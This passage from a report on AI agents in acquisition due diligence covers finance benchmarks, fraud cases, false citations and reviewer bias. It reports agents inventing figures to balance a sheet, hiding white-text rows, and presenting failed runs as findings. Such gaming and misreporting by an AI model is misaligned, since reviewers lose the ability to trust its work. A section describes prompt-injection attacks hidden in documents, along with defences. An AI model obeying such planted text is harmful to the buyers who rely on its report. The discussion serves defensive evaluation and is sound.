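| Revenue | £33.3 million | £32.2 million |
| Gross margin | 38.0% | 35.8% |
| Gross profit | £12.6 million | £11.5 million |

If overheads are the same in both cases, EBITDA differs by £1.1 million. For a buyer who prices Calder on its 2026 earnings, that difference is worth almost £9 million.

Next, we ask what would have to happen for the managers to be right. Suppose the Ellerby contract fixes prices until December 2027. If Ellerby still provides 31% of revenue at a 35.8% margin, the margin on all other sales has to rise to 39.0% for the average to reach 38%. An accountant would ask to see signed price increases or cheaper supply contracts that could produce that rise.

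Agents rarely challenge an assumption they are given unless told to, according to Sonwalkar. The buyer's instructions should therefore require the software to compare every assumption that affects the price with Calder's past results, and to look for evidence against it.

### Following a finding through to the price

The clause that lets Ellerby leave if Calder changes owner contains no amount, so someone has to work out what it could cost. Ellerby's 31% of revenue is about £9.4 million. At the average gross margin, those sales earn about £3.4 million of gross profit. If Ellerby left and Calder couldn't cut its overheads, adjusted EBITDA would fall from £5.6 million to about £2.2 million. At eight times EBITDA, the valuation would fall from £44.8 million to about £17.9 million.

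The buyer shouldn't just deduct £27 million, because Ellerby may well stay. The buyer could instead refuse to complete the purchase until Ellerby agrees in writing to continue, or hold back part of the price until the contract is renewed. Pereyra (2026), in *Extending Legal Agent Bench to M&A Due Diligence*, an announcement from the legal AI company Harvey, lists several other parts of a deal that a finding can change, including whether the buyer purchases the company or only its assets. He also points out that a change-of-control clause in a million-dollar contract might stop one deal but be only an inconvenience in another. A general list of "serious" clauses therefore can't replace an understanding of the particular deal.

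Smaller corrections also change other figures. Suppose the accountants discover that £0.1 million of the cost of moving Calder's factory was rent that the company will keep paying. Adjusted EBITDA falls to £5.5 million and the valuation to £44.0 million. If a bank will lend three times EBITDA, the loan shrinks from £16.8 million to £16.5 million, which changes the interest and the buyer's expected return. Linked formulas update all of these figures in a spreadsheet, but not in a written summary that gives EBITDA as £5.6 million. A program can search the text for the old figure and for every figure calculated from it.

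### DeepFinance

The most relevant test of these skills is DeepFinance, which Sonwalkar and three co-authors published in November 2026. It has 21 assignments from private equity and investment banking, which take a professional 27.1 hours on average. Each comes with about 19 files, such as spreadsheets, contracts, emails and chat logs, some of which contradict each other. Finance professionals wrote an average of 84 grading criteria for each assignment, covering the results, the use of evidence and the soundness of the decisions. An agent can earn credit for good steps even if its final answer is wrong.

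The team tested 22 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, and ran each one ten times per assignment. These are six of the results:

| Model | Criteria met | Cost per assignment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.6% | $6.73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.8% | $8.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.6% | $6.94 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.3% | $1.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45.6% | $12.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 41.4% | $2.84 |

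The differences among the top four are within the margin of error. The weakest model, Inkling Small, met 10.9% of the criteria.

The 57.6% score measures how many criteria the agent met, not how many assignments were good enough to use. A single mistake can fail several criteria, because one wrong earnings figure can make the valuation, the loan and the investor's return wrong too. Every criterion also counts equally, so an agent could meet most of them and still recommend the wrong price.

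The benchmark has no human score, so the results don't show how far the agents are from a competent team. The agents also couldn't ask questions, whereas a junior analyst could ask which figure is final. Julius, the company behind the benchmark, sells AI software for data analysis, so it may benefit if general-purpose models look inadequate without extra tools. None of its products appears in the ranking.

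Many of the failures came from wrong inputs. In a lending assignment, agents used the wrong earnings subtotal to calculate how much a company could borrow. In another, on drug royalties, they applied the payment caps and milestones correctly, but to a forecast that omitted a sales channel.

### Pricing Corliss

One assignment concerns a company called Corliss, whose name and records the team anonymised. An investment committee meets that afternoon, and the agent has 18 files and a short message from a colleague. Declan, on the selling side, wants $50.5 million when the sale completes and another $3 million if two parts for a customer programme called Quarrie both go into production. The colleague asks what this would cost and what price to recommend.

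The agent first has to reconcile Corliss's records, which gives EBITDA of $7.180 million for 2025. It then has to decide which customer programmes count under the buyer's own pricing rules. That raises EBITDA to a sustainable level of $7.520 million. The difference matters because the buyer values Corliss at 8.735 times EBITDA, the median for similar companies:

| US$ million | Sustainable EBITDA | Unadjusted EBITDA |
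|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | 7.520 | 7.180 |
| Enterprise value, at 8.735 times EBITDA | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| Net debt | −11.3 | −11.3 |
| Working capital adjustment | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Value of the shares | 53.9 | 50.9 |

An agent that used the second column would undervalue Corliss by $3 million, even though its arithmetic was correct and its citation genuine. A citation checker would find nothing wrong, because Corliss did earn $7.180 million. The agent's mistake would be treating last year's earnings as the level the company can sustain.

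The multiple depends on a similar choice. One of the comparable companies, Ellery, ends its financial year in March, so its annual earnings don't cover the same period as Corliss's, which follow the calendar year. The agent has to take Ellery's earnings for the year to March 2025, subtract the nine months to December 2024 and add the nine months to December 2025. All three figures are in the files, but the colleague doesn't mention the mismatch in the message.

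The Quarrie payment requires a judgement about probability. Both parts need the same approval, which has a 95% chance of success, and each part then needs its own field trial, with a 90% chance. The chance that both reach production is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 76.95%

The buyer's rules require at least 80%, so sustainable EBITDA should exclude Quarrie's earnings. An agent that considered each part separately would get 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% and might wrongly include them. An agent that counted the shared approval twice would get 73.1%, so it would make the right decision about EBITDA but calculate the wrong expected cost for Declan's offer.

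Declan's offer has another problem. A group of shareholders called Hale must receive $18.5 million in cash at completion, and $50.5 million isn't quite enough to achieve that under his terms. The buyer would have to pay at least $50.603 million. Adding the later payment, weighted by its probability, gives

50.603 + 0.7695 × 3.00 ≈ $52.91 million

An offer with no later payment would need only $50.803 million, so the model answer recommends that instead.

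### The saving that every frontier attempt missed

That lower price depends on when the sale completes, and the sale documents let the buyer choose the date. If it chooses 1 April 2026, just after the third anniversary of an earlier share issue, the shareholders divide the money differently and the Hale group reaches its $18.5 million at that lower price. If the sale completed earlier, the buyer would need to pay $52.058 million.

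Sonwalkar reports that moving the completion date of one acquisition would have saved $1.25 million, and that every attempt by the frontier models missed the saving, although several of them identified that the buyer could choose the date. The paper doesn't name the deal, but the figures match Corliss.

The two mistakes would be worse in combination. This table assumes that net debt and working capital are the same on both dates:

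| EBITDA used | Most the buyer should pay | Earlier completion, at $52.1 million | 1 April completion, at $50.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable, $7.520 million | $53.9 million | Affordable, with $1.8 million to spare | Affordable, with $3.1 million to spare |
| Unadjusted, $7.180 million | $50.9 million | Too expensive by $1.1 million | Affordable, with $0.1 million to spare |

A buyer could make either mistake alone and still do the deal, but a buyer who made both would walk away from a company it could afford, even if every sentence in its report agreed with the document it cited.

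### Other tests of long assignments

Several other benchmarks use long assignments, but they test different parts of the work. In Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierFinance*, a benchmark from the data company S&P Global and its AI subsidiary Kensho, agents build 25 complete financial models, including buyouts, mergers and cash flow valuations. Experts graded ten of the assignments without relying on an AI marker:

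| | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Average time | 18.3 hours | 0.97 hours | 0.71 hours |
| Models quicker to rebuild than to fix | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.4 beat the human expert on three of the ten. Both AI models are now several versions old, so the gap may have narrowed or closed. The professionals also missed some criteria. Their spreadsheets generally worked, but some of their forecasts used flat percentages of sales or short historical averages despite a visible trend.

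The agents made more basic mistakes. They linked forecasts to the wrong periods, replaced formulas with typed-in numbers, and sometimes invented figures to make a balance sheet balance. One built about 88 hidden rows with white text to imitate a standard spreadsheet function. A reviewer who checked only whether the balance sheet balanced would have approved some of this work.

FrontierFinance tests source selection less than DeepFinance does. In its example of a buyout of the games company Electronic Arts, the instructions say to use the supplied deal assumptions if they conflict with public filings, so the agent doesn't have to decide which source to trust.

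Krumdick and colleagues also found that an AI grader consistently gave the agents higher scores than experts did, even with a detailed marking guide. The DeepFinance paper doesn't state whether people or models did its grading, so its scores may have a similar bias.

Harvey's benchmark adds scale, with more than 3,500 documents in the data room of one invented company, Sentinel Cloud Security, about as many as in Calder's. Pereyra describes three kinds of planted problem. Some are explicit, such as a customer's right to leave after the company is sold. Others are missing documents, such as proof that the company owns or leases an office. The hardest require an agent to combine clues from different documents, such as legal memos and technical specifications that together show a risk to the company's intellectual property.

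An agent must find the problems and write a memo explaining why they matter and recommending what to do. Graders check the memo against hundreds of criteria. The July 2026 announcement gave no scores. According to Pereyra, a likely cause of failure is that developers train most agents to search efficiently, whereas diligence requires them to read everything.

Westworld Finance Diligence Bench, from August 2026, covers a complete acquisition process. Its maker, Halluminate, wrote 88 problems with finance professionals, using anonymised data from private deals. Agents work on simulated desktops and may need hundreds of steps. According to Sonwalkar, the score depends only on the final output, so an agent that reached the right price by a wrong method would lose no marks. Halluminate has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells financial training environments to AI developers (Shao,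 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*).

Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's work rather than on finance. Its October 2026 test had 11 tasks, including designing charts, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had about the same information as a new employee and one attempt per task, with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the criteria. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still consider this a failure because a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

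One of those failures shows how a model can draw a false conclusion from accurate data. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. The equivalent mistake at Calder would be treating 14 unreadable files as evidence that no other customer can leave.

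Newer models have not solved the problem. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

### Rules that a program can check

Some of the reasoning in a deal follows exact rules. A loan covenant, for example, is a borrower's promise to the bank, often to keep a financial ratio within a limit. Suppose Calder has promised to keep its net debt at or below three times EBITDA. If B is its borrowings, C its cash and E its EBITDA, Calder complies when

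B − C ≤ 3 × E

Calder has loans of £9.4 million and cash of £2.3 million, so its net debt is £7.1 million. With EBITDA of £5.6 million, the limit on net debt is £16.8 million. If Ellerby left, EBITDA would fall to about £2.2 million and the limit to £6.7 million, so Calder would break its promise and the bank might be able to demand repayment. A program can also calculate the lowest EBITDA that would keep Calder within the limit, which is £2.37 million.

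Rules about who receives the sale price work in the same way. Take a simplified version of Corliss, in which one group of investors receives a fixed amount L first and the Hale group receives a share h of what remains. For the Hale group to receive $18.5 million, the price P must satisfy

h × (P − L) ≥ 18.5

so the lowest possible price is L + 18.5/h. If h is 40% and L is $5 million, the price is $51.25 million. If L falls to $4 million after a certain date, the price falls to $50.25 million.

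A solver is a program that searches for values that meet a set of conditions, or proves that none exist. Given the full payout rules and the dates open to the buyer, a solver could find the date with the lowest price and prove that no permitted date is cheaper. It would have found the saving that the agents missed.

### Translating a contract into logic

The proof applies only to the rules as someone has written them for the solver. If the person or model that translated Corliss's documents had entered an earlier completion date as a fixed fact, the solver would have returned $52.058 million and correctly proved that no lower price works on that date.

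The covenant is easy to mistranslate too. Many people would write it as a ratio:

(B − C)/E ≤ 3

The two versions give the same result when Calder's EBITDA is positive, but not when it is negative. With EBITDA of −£1 million, the ratio is −7.1. That is below three, so a company in serious trouble passes the second version of the test, while the first correctly reports a breach.

The definition of EBITDA can also change the result. The accountants deducted £0.2 million from Calder's EBITDA because the founder takes a low salary. A loan agreement might use the salary Calder actually pays. After the loss of Ellerby, EBITDA on that definition would be about £2.4 million and the limit £7.3 million, so Calder would comply. A model that took "EBITDA" from the diligence report instead of the loan agreement would report a breach that hadn't happened.

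Other terms cannot be translated into rules that a program can apply. A contract may require "reasonable" efforts or let the buyer withdraw after a "material adverse change". A program can record that such a term applies, but a lawyer has to decide whether the facts satisfy it.

Software can confirm that a translation follows the grammar of a formal language, as it did in the engineering test with 604 cases, but a grammatical translation can still have the wrong meaning. The buyer can look for such errors by testing the translated rules on cases with known answers. Borrowers usually send their bank regular certificates showing how they calculated each covenant. If the translated rule reproduces the figures in Calder's past certificates, it probably uses the right definitions of debt and EBITDA.

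Past certificates won't test a rule that has never applied, such as the treatment of a loss, so the testers should add invented cases. These should include negative earnings, figures just above and below each limit, and the day before, the day of and the day after any anniversary. A lawyer should work out the expected answers from the contract without seeing the formula.

### What a reviewer can check in the rest

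No program can prove that Ellerby will stay or that Calder's margin will recover, but a reviewer can check whether the report gives good reasons for what it assumes. That requires the software to record its decisions as well as its sources:

| Decision | What the report should show | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Which source to use | Every conflicting figure and the reason for the choice | Whether the listed items explain the whole difference |
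| Whether to accept a forecast | Past results and the evidence for any change | Whether the evidence supports a change of that size |
| How to handle a correction | Every figure and sentence that depends on it | Whether all of them changed |
| What a finding means | Its effect on the price or the terms | Whether the effect follows and another remedy would work better |

The reviewer can then reverse the judgements one at a time and see how much the valuation changes. Treating Calder's £0.3 million factory move as a recurring cost would lower the valuation by £2.4 million, while losing Ellerby would lower it by £27 million. The judgement about Ellerby therefore deserves far more of the reviewer's time, even if the model expresses equal confidence in both.

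Some judgements will remain open to dispute. Two experienced investors could accept the same facts about Ellerby and still disagree about whether it will leave, and nobody can mark an estimate right or wrong until Ellerby decides. The reviewer can require the report to state its estimate, give the evidence for it and show the price under other estimates.

Missed opportunities are harder to catch, because a record of the decisions an agent made doesn't include the ones it never considered. DeepFinance has a model answer for Corliss that includes the saving, but Calder's reviewer has no such answer to check the report against. Software could help by reading every contract and listing each clause that gives the buyer a choice, such as setting a date, ending an agreement or repaying a loan early. The agent would then have to state in the report what each choice is worth. For Corliss, the list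 would have included the right to choose the completion date, and the agent would have had to compare the price on different dates.

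## Source documents that are false, outdated or hostile

The seller writes or selects most of the documents in a data room, so a report can agree with all of them and still be false. Comparing the documents with each other helps only against careless fraud, because a careful forger makes them agree.

### A customer list with 4.25 million rows

In 2021 JPMorgan Chase paid $175 million for Frank, a company that helped American students apply for financial aid. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Startup CEO Charlie Javice Sentenced To 85 Months In Prison*, Frank's founder told the bank that the company had 4.25 million users when it had about 300,000. A user meant someone who had opened an account and given their name, email address and phone number.

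When the bank asked for proof, Javice and a colleague asked Frank's director of engineering to generate an artificial list of users. The director refused, so Javice hired an outside data scientist to do it. She gave the list to Acxiom, a data company both sides had agreed on, and Acxiom correctly confirmed to the bank that the list had more than 4.25 million rows. A language model with the same task would have given the same answer and cited the right file.

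Acxiom's review cost $1,695, Fortune (2025) reports. An Acxiom executive testified that JPMorgan had twice turned down chances to verify the users, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Chose Not to Verify Javice's User Data, Witness Says* (2025). Acxiom had offered to check whether the phone numbers belonged to the names and addresses on the list, according to Beltran's *Wall Street hails Charlie Javice conviction* (2025). Javice had refused to show the bank the users' details, citing privacy, but Acxiom could have done this check without passing on any names.

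A tiny sample would have been enough. Even if the list had included all 300,000 real users, a row picked at random would have had a 7% chance of being one of them. The chance that five such rows were all real users would have been less than two in a million.

Matching phone numbers would not have caught a better forgery. Javice also bought data on 4.5 million real students for $105,000, to cover up the lie after the sale. A phone check on that list could have confirmed that the students existed, but not that they had used Frank. To confirm that they had, someone has to contact a sample of them and ask. JPMorgan did something similar only after it owned the company, when it sent marketing emails to 400,000 supposed users. Just 28% reached an active account, according to *JPMorgan’s acquisition of Frank yields a mere 10 new clients*.

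A jury convicted Javice of fraud in 2025, and Stempel (2026) reports that the judge has since refused her a new trial.

### Evidence that the seller doesn't control

Software can rank every source by how easily the seller could have changed it:

| Rank | Kind of source | Example for Calder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An outside party's direct reply to the buyer's team | The bank's statement of Calder's loans |
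| 2 | An official record that someone other than the seller made | A court judgment against Calder |
| 3 | An outside party's document that came through the seller | A bank statement in the data room |
| 4 | The seller's records, after an audit | The 2025 audited accounts |
| 5 | The seller's other records and explanations | Management accounts and forecasts |

Accounts on a public register belong in the fourth row, because the company wrote them. At first, nearly all of the 60 material claims in Calder's report will rest on evidence from the bottom three rows. The buyer should start by confirming the claims that affect the price most, such as those about the bank loans and the sales to Ellerby.

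AI can do much of the work in the usual checks, but most of them also need access that only people can arrange:

| Check | What software can do | What needs outside access or a person |
|---|---|---|
| Bank confirmation | Draft the request and compare the reply with the accounts | Calder has to authorise its bank to reply directly to the accountants |
| Customer confirmation | Pick the sample and compare the replies with the ledger | The seller has to allow contact, and the customers have to answer |
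| Public registers | Search them and compare the entries with the data room | Some registers restrict access, and a person may have to resolve similar names |
| Matching cash to invoices | Match every receipt with an invoice | The bank has to supply the statements, and a person has to follow up odd payments |

Asking the seller for more documents is not independent confirmation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Senior Executives Of Telecom Company Charged In Accounting Fraud Scheme* describes the 2022 sale of Mobileum, a software company, at a value of $915 million. The buyer repeatedly asked why Mobileum had so much revenue that it had not yet invoiced. Prosecutors allege that two executives had staff create fictitious invoices to satisfy the buyer and made sure the customers never received them. An agent that asked the same question and read the invoices would probably have considered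 the question answered. If the allegations are true, a call to a customer could have exposed the scheme.

Confirmations can be forged too. In a lawsuit over more than $500 million of loans to a telecoms group, lenders allege that emails confirming over $26 million of customers' debts came from imitation web domains. One was "belgacomics.com", imitating a customer whose real domain was "bics.com", according to Nicholson, in *BlackRock’s HPS Among Lenders Suing Telecom Exec for Alleged $500M Fraud*. A program can catch this by comparing the sender's domain with the customer's real one, as long as the buyer's team found the real one independently of the data room.

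A phone call is safe only if the buyer's team finds the number independently. In November 2026, US prosecutors charged three men over an alleged $129 million fraud that used AI to impersonate executives and British lawyers, according to Law360's *US Charges 3 Over $129M AI Scam Using Fake UK Lawyers*.

The reply should also come from whoever holds the money. Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, claimed to hold large sums in accounts managed by trustees. The Irish Times (2023) reports that a former manager told a Munich court he had forged bank statements and balance confirmations for one trustee, which forwarded them to the auditor, EY. Fortune (2020) reports that the Philippine banks that supposedly held $2.1 billion told EY in 2020 that the statements it had seen were spurious. One of them said that Wirecard was "not even a depositor". Even a direct reply can be false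 if the seller has bribed someone at the bank, so a large balance should be backed by a second kind of evidence.

Matching cash to invoices helps verify sales, because fictitious customers don't normally pay. The check can fail if money from another source is made to look like customers' payments. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud* concerns a car-parts supplier that went bankrupt in 2025. Its founder allegedly borrowed through other companies he owned, then routed the money through an entity that collected customers' payments, so that the loans looked like income from sales. A program that compared only dates and amounts might have accepted them. A program should also check that the payer is the customer, and search company registers for other companies that the seller's owners control, since their debts won't appear under the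 seller's name.

Cash matching wouldn't reveal that Calder's managers had booked £0.4 million of December profit on pumps that left the factory in January, because the customers did pay. The haulier's collection records would show it. At eight times EBITDA, the early booking would add £3.2 million to the valuation.

### Which version a claim rests on

Honest sellers also upload documents that no longer apply. Suppose Calder and Ellerby signed an amendment in February 2026 that cut Ellerby's prices by 4%. The original contract is genuine and signed, but its prices are out of date. If Ellerby buys the same quantity, the cut will reduce EBITDA by about £375,000 a year and the valuation by £3.0 million.

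Software should therefore store a contract and its amendments as one record and work out which terms apply on a given date. If the data room holds a third amendment but no second one, the missing amendment belongs on the gap list.

An agent may find a draft contract before the signed one, because the signed contract is often a scan, while the draft is a clean text file that software can search more easily. A program can compare the two versions word by word and list the differences. A lawyer should check that everyone who had to sign the final version did so.

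A superseded document can still be the right one for some questions. An accountant needs Calder's restated 2024 figures to compare its 2024 margin with 2025, but needs the original figures to reconstruct what Calder told its bank in early 2025. Each claim should therefore rest on a named version of a document. When a later version appears, the claim should no longer count as checked until someone has compared the two versions.

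For the price cut, the record might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Ellerby's prices fell by 4% |
| Source | Ellerby contract, first amendment, page 2 |
| Status | Signed by both parties |
| In force | From 1 February 2026 |
| File fingerprint | A code computed from the file's contents |
| Last search for a later version | 3 March 2026 |

The fingerprint, which engineers call a hash, changes if anyone alters the file. If the seller replaces a document but keeps its name, the program will detect the change and reopen every claim that depends on that document. The "last modified" date is much weaker evidence, because copying a file can change the date.

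### Text that steers the software

A document can also contain text meant for the AI, not the buyer. A language model receives its instructions and the documents as one stream of text, a weakness that *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, calls "control-data confusion". The model may therefore obey an instruction in a contract to rate that contract as low risk. This is called prompt injection. The instruction may be invisible on the page but present in the text software extracts, and web pages can contain such instructions too.

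*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that job applicants already hide text in their CVs to influence screening, in about 1% of 196,682 real CVs. More than 90% of these insertions contained no instructions, only extra material such as skills, so a filter that looks for commands would miss most of them. Nobody seems to have published a rate for data rooms. Sellers have more money at stake than job applicants, but hidden text would be damning evidence against them in court.

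*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models through emails, files and web pages. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the model do something harmful without showing any sign of it in its final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

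In one scenario, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails. A successful attack made the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. At Calder, the equivalent would be a report that left out the Ellerby clause. The log would show that the software had opened the contract, so comparing the log with the data room's index would not reveal the omission.

The attackers had more information than most real ones would, and most of the models ran with their reasoning modes off, so the rates in a data room may be lower. But attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 78%. All 13 models now have successors, which may resist better. However, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance, so a buyer shouldn't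 assume that a newer model is safe.

One of the detectors that Zhang and colleagues built limits the damage by comparing an image of each page with the extracted text and flagging any text that a person couldn't see. Scanned contracts often contain an invisible copy of their text, which scanning software adds to make them searchable. In a data room, the detector should therefore flag only hidden text that differs from the visible page.

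Keeping the document separate from the instructions seems to work better than filtering. In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) tested both on artificial CVs and counted an attack as successful only if it changed the screening result. Separation alone stopped every attack, while the full set of filters without it let 16.7% through. But attackers adapt, and Dziemian and colleagues note that newer attacks have beaten defences that once scored perfectly.

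Neither defence deals with a document that is visible, well written and misleading. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tests trading agents on such material, including text that presents only a few selected indicators. Even an honest opinion can sway a model. In a case study in *Fin-Bias* (2026), a version of Meta's Llama 3 followed the investment rating in an analyst's report, but gave a different rating when the researchers removed the analyst's rating from the report. Calder's buyer could likewise remove the seller's conclusions from the sales brochure before asking a model to assess the business.

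The most dependable protection is to limit what a manipulated model can do. The model that reads the Ellerby contract only has to return answers, quotations and page numbers, so it doesn't need internet access, the ability to send messages or permission to edit findings from other files. Without these, a hostile contract could corrupt its own entry but not the other 2,999. Ordinary code, which can't follow instructions in a document, should also search each contract for phrases such as "change of control". If the code finds one and the model's answer is that there is no such clause, a lawyer should read the contract.

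### Web pages that copy each other

The market section of the report depends on sources outside the data room, and language models may have written many of those too. Suppose three web pages report 7% annual growth in demand for utility pumps. If a model wrote all three from the same earlier article, the buyer has only one source.

Independent pages are much stronger evidence than copies of one page. Suppose the buyer starts with even odds that the 7% figure is right, and a page is nine times as likely to print 7% if the figure is right as if it is wrong. One page raises the probability to 90%. Three independent pages raise it to 99.9%, but adding two copies of the first page leaves it at 90%.

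An invented study can become harder to detect once real pages cite it. If someone publishes a report that cites the study from Calder's draft, and another site summarises that report, the next agent to search will find two real pages that mention the study. Both links work and both pages support the claim, so a citation checker would approve them.

Software should trace each figure back to its first publication and count independent sources, not the pages that repeat them. Publication dates help, and so do shared mistakes, because independent writers are unlikely to misspell the same name or misplace the same decimal point. Detecting whether a machine wrote a page is less useful, because a machine-written page can report an official statistic correctly and a human journalist can copy an error. Calder's growth rate should trace back to something like a regulator's data on what water utilities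 plan to spend. If it traces back only to an article with no data behind it, it stays on the gap list.

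## Human review, second models and who answers for errors

Someone has to read and sign Calder's report. Deloitte and KPMG, two of the world's largest accounting firms, have released reports with false citations that their own reviewers missed or never checked and that outsiders later found.

### Three reports that got through

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The final report was dated 4 July 2025. Seven weeks later, a journalist sent the department a list of errors that a welfare academic had found, according to emails and letters the department released. The report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that don't exist, one of them on five pages. It also gave a real article a false title and made errors in summarizing a court case.

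The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte's staff also used it to complete citations and summarise the court case, and the firm later accepted that this had probably contributed to the errors. Deloitte broke its own policy by not telling the client about this use. The final instalment depended on a report of professional quality, so the department demanded A$97,587 back, about 22% of a contract worth some A$440,000. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte repaid it. The firm corrected the report and kept its findings.

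Deloitte's Canadian firm had similar trouble with a 526-page health staffing plan, for which Newfoundland and Labrador paid nearly C$1.6 million. Six months after the province published it, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations to papers that did not exist or appeared not to. The plan cited one of them to support the claim that paying staff to stay costs less than recruiting and training new ones. A researcher named as a co-author told the newspaper that her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for it.

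Deloitte stood by its recommendations and said AI was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). The province asked the firm to check its own work (Global News, *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations*). The province's accounting regulator, which can suspend or restrict a firm's licence, also received a complaint (The Independent, *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*). In August 2026 the regulator said it couldn't investigate (Brake, 2026, *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*).

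KPMG's October 2025 report was about how companies use AI agents to serve customers. *Chasing the Hallucinations*, an investigation by GPTZero, which sells a citation checker, found that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately pointed to a real source. Most of the citations, 28 in all, matched a real source but had a reworded title or other false details. The other 12 were too vague to trace.

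The claims were often wrong too. GPTZero judged that, of the 33 sources it could match, 12 supported KPMG's claim, seven supported part of it and 14 didn't support it. One case study about AI agents cited a page on which the "agents" were people. Constantin (2026) reports in *KPMG pulled its AI report* that UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London said KPMG had wrongly described their use of AI. According to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*, the Financial Times also verified errors that the investigators had found.

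KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026, eight months after publishing it. The firm said in a statement printed in City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* that it expects its staff to validate content and verify sources. GPTZero suspects that nobody did, and infers from the pattern of mistakes that an AI tool wrote the citations.

None of these was a diligence report. Governments and KPMG had published their reports, so academics, journalists and the organisations described could check them. A diligence report is confidential, so if it cites a study that doesn't exist, Calder's buyer may not find out until after it owns the company, if at all.

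### A survey of finance professionals

In September 2026, Macabacus, which sells software for financial models and presentations, published a survey of its users. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reports that 62% believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Of those, 46% answered "probably, but no one noticed", so no more than about a third of all respondents were reporting an error that somebody had noticed.

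The survey measures individuals' beliefs, so it can't show what share of firms have sent out an error, despite the article's title. Macabacus also has an interest in the result because it sells to firms that worry about mistakes in their documents.

In the Macabacus survey, only 23% of firms had a full set of safeguards, which it defined as approved tools, accuracy checks, brand rules and a structured review. About 85% of respondents spent at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated work before it went to a client. At five minutes a claim, half an hour covers six of the 400 claims in Calder's report. Junior staff were more likely than senior staff to say that AI had made them more confident in their work (43% to 29%), and juniors often produce the drafts that seniors review.

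### Automation bias

People tend to accept a computer's output when they should check the evidence themselves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It can lead a reviewer to approve a wrong answer or miss a problem the computer didn't mention.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured the second kind in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, using a simulated flight. Some participants had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. When the aid missed an event that the instruments showed, participants with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. An accountant who starts with a draft that omits the Ellerby clause is in the same position as the participants with the aid.

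For the first kind of mistake, Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists breast scans with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
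| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of these scans wrong.

The experiment closest to due diligence is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023). In one task, consultants from Boston Consulting Group had to advise a company using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it. GPT-4 is now old and a current model might solve that task, but the consultants' willingness to follow a plausible answer may have changed less than the models have.

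Better models could make reviewers worse at catching errors. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An accountant who has checked 200 correct figures in a row may likewise stop reading carefully.

Adding reviewers doesn't help if none of them is responsible for checking the sources. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero found AI-invented citations in at least 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Three or more experts had reviewed each paper, presumably concentrating on the research rather than the reference list.

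One way to remove the reviewer's temptation to agree with the draft is to hide its answer at first. For a figure such as Calder's bank loans, the reviewer gets the question and the page, writes down £9.4 million, and only then sees that the draft has £4.9 million. This doesn't test whether the software picked the right page, so for the most important figures the reviewer should also find the source without help. To catch omissions, the reviewer should read a few important contracts before opening the draft.

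### A review plan for Calder

The buyer can check every claim where errors would be expensive and sample the rest. An accountant who didn't operate the software checks all 60 material claims, which takes about five hours. A second accountant separately checks any of these claims that could change the valuation by more than the buyer's limit of £500,000.

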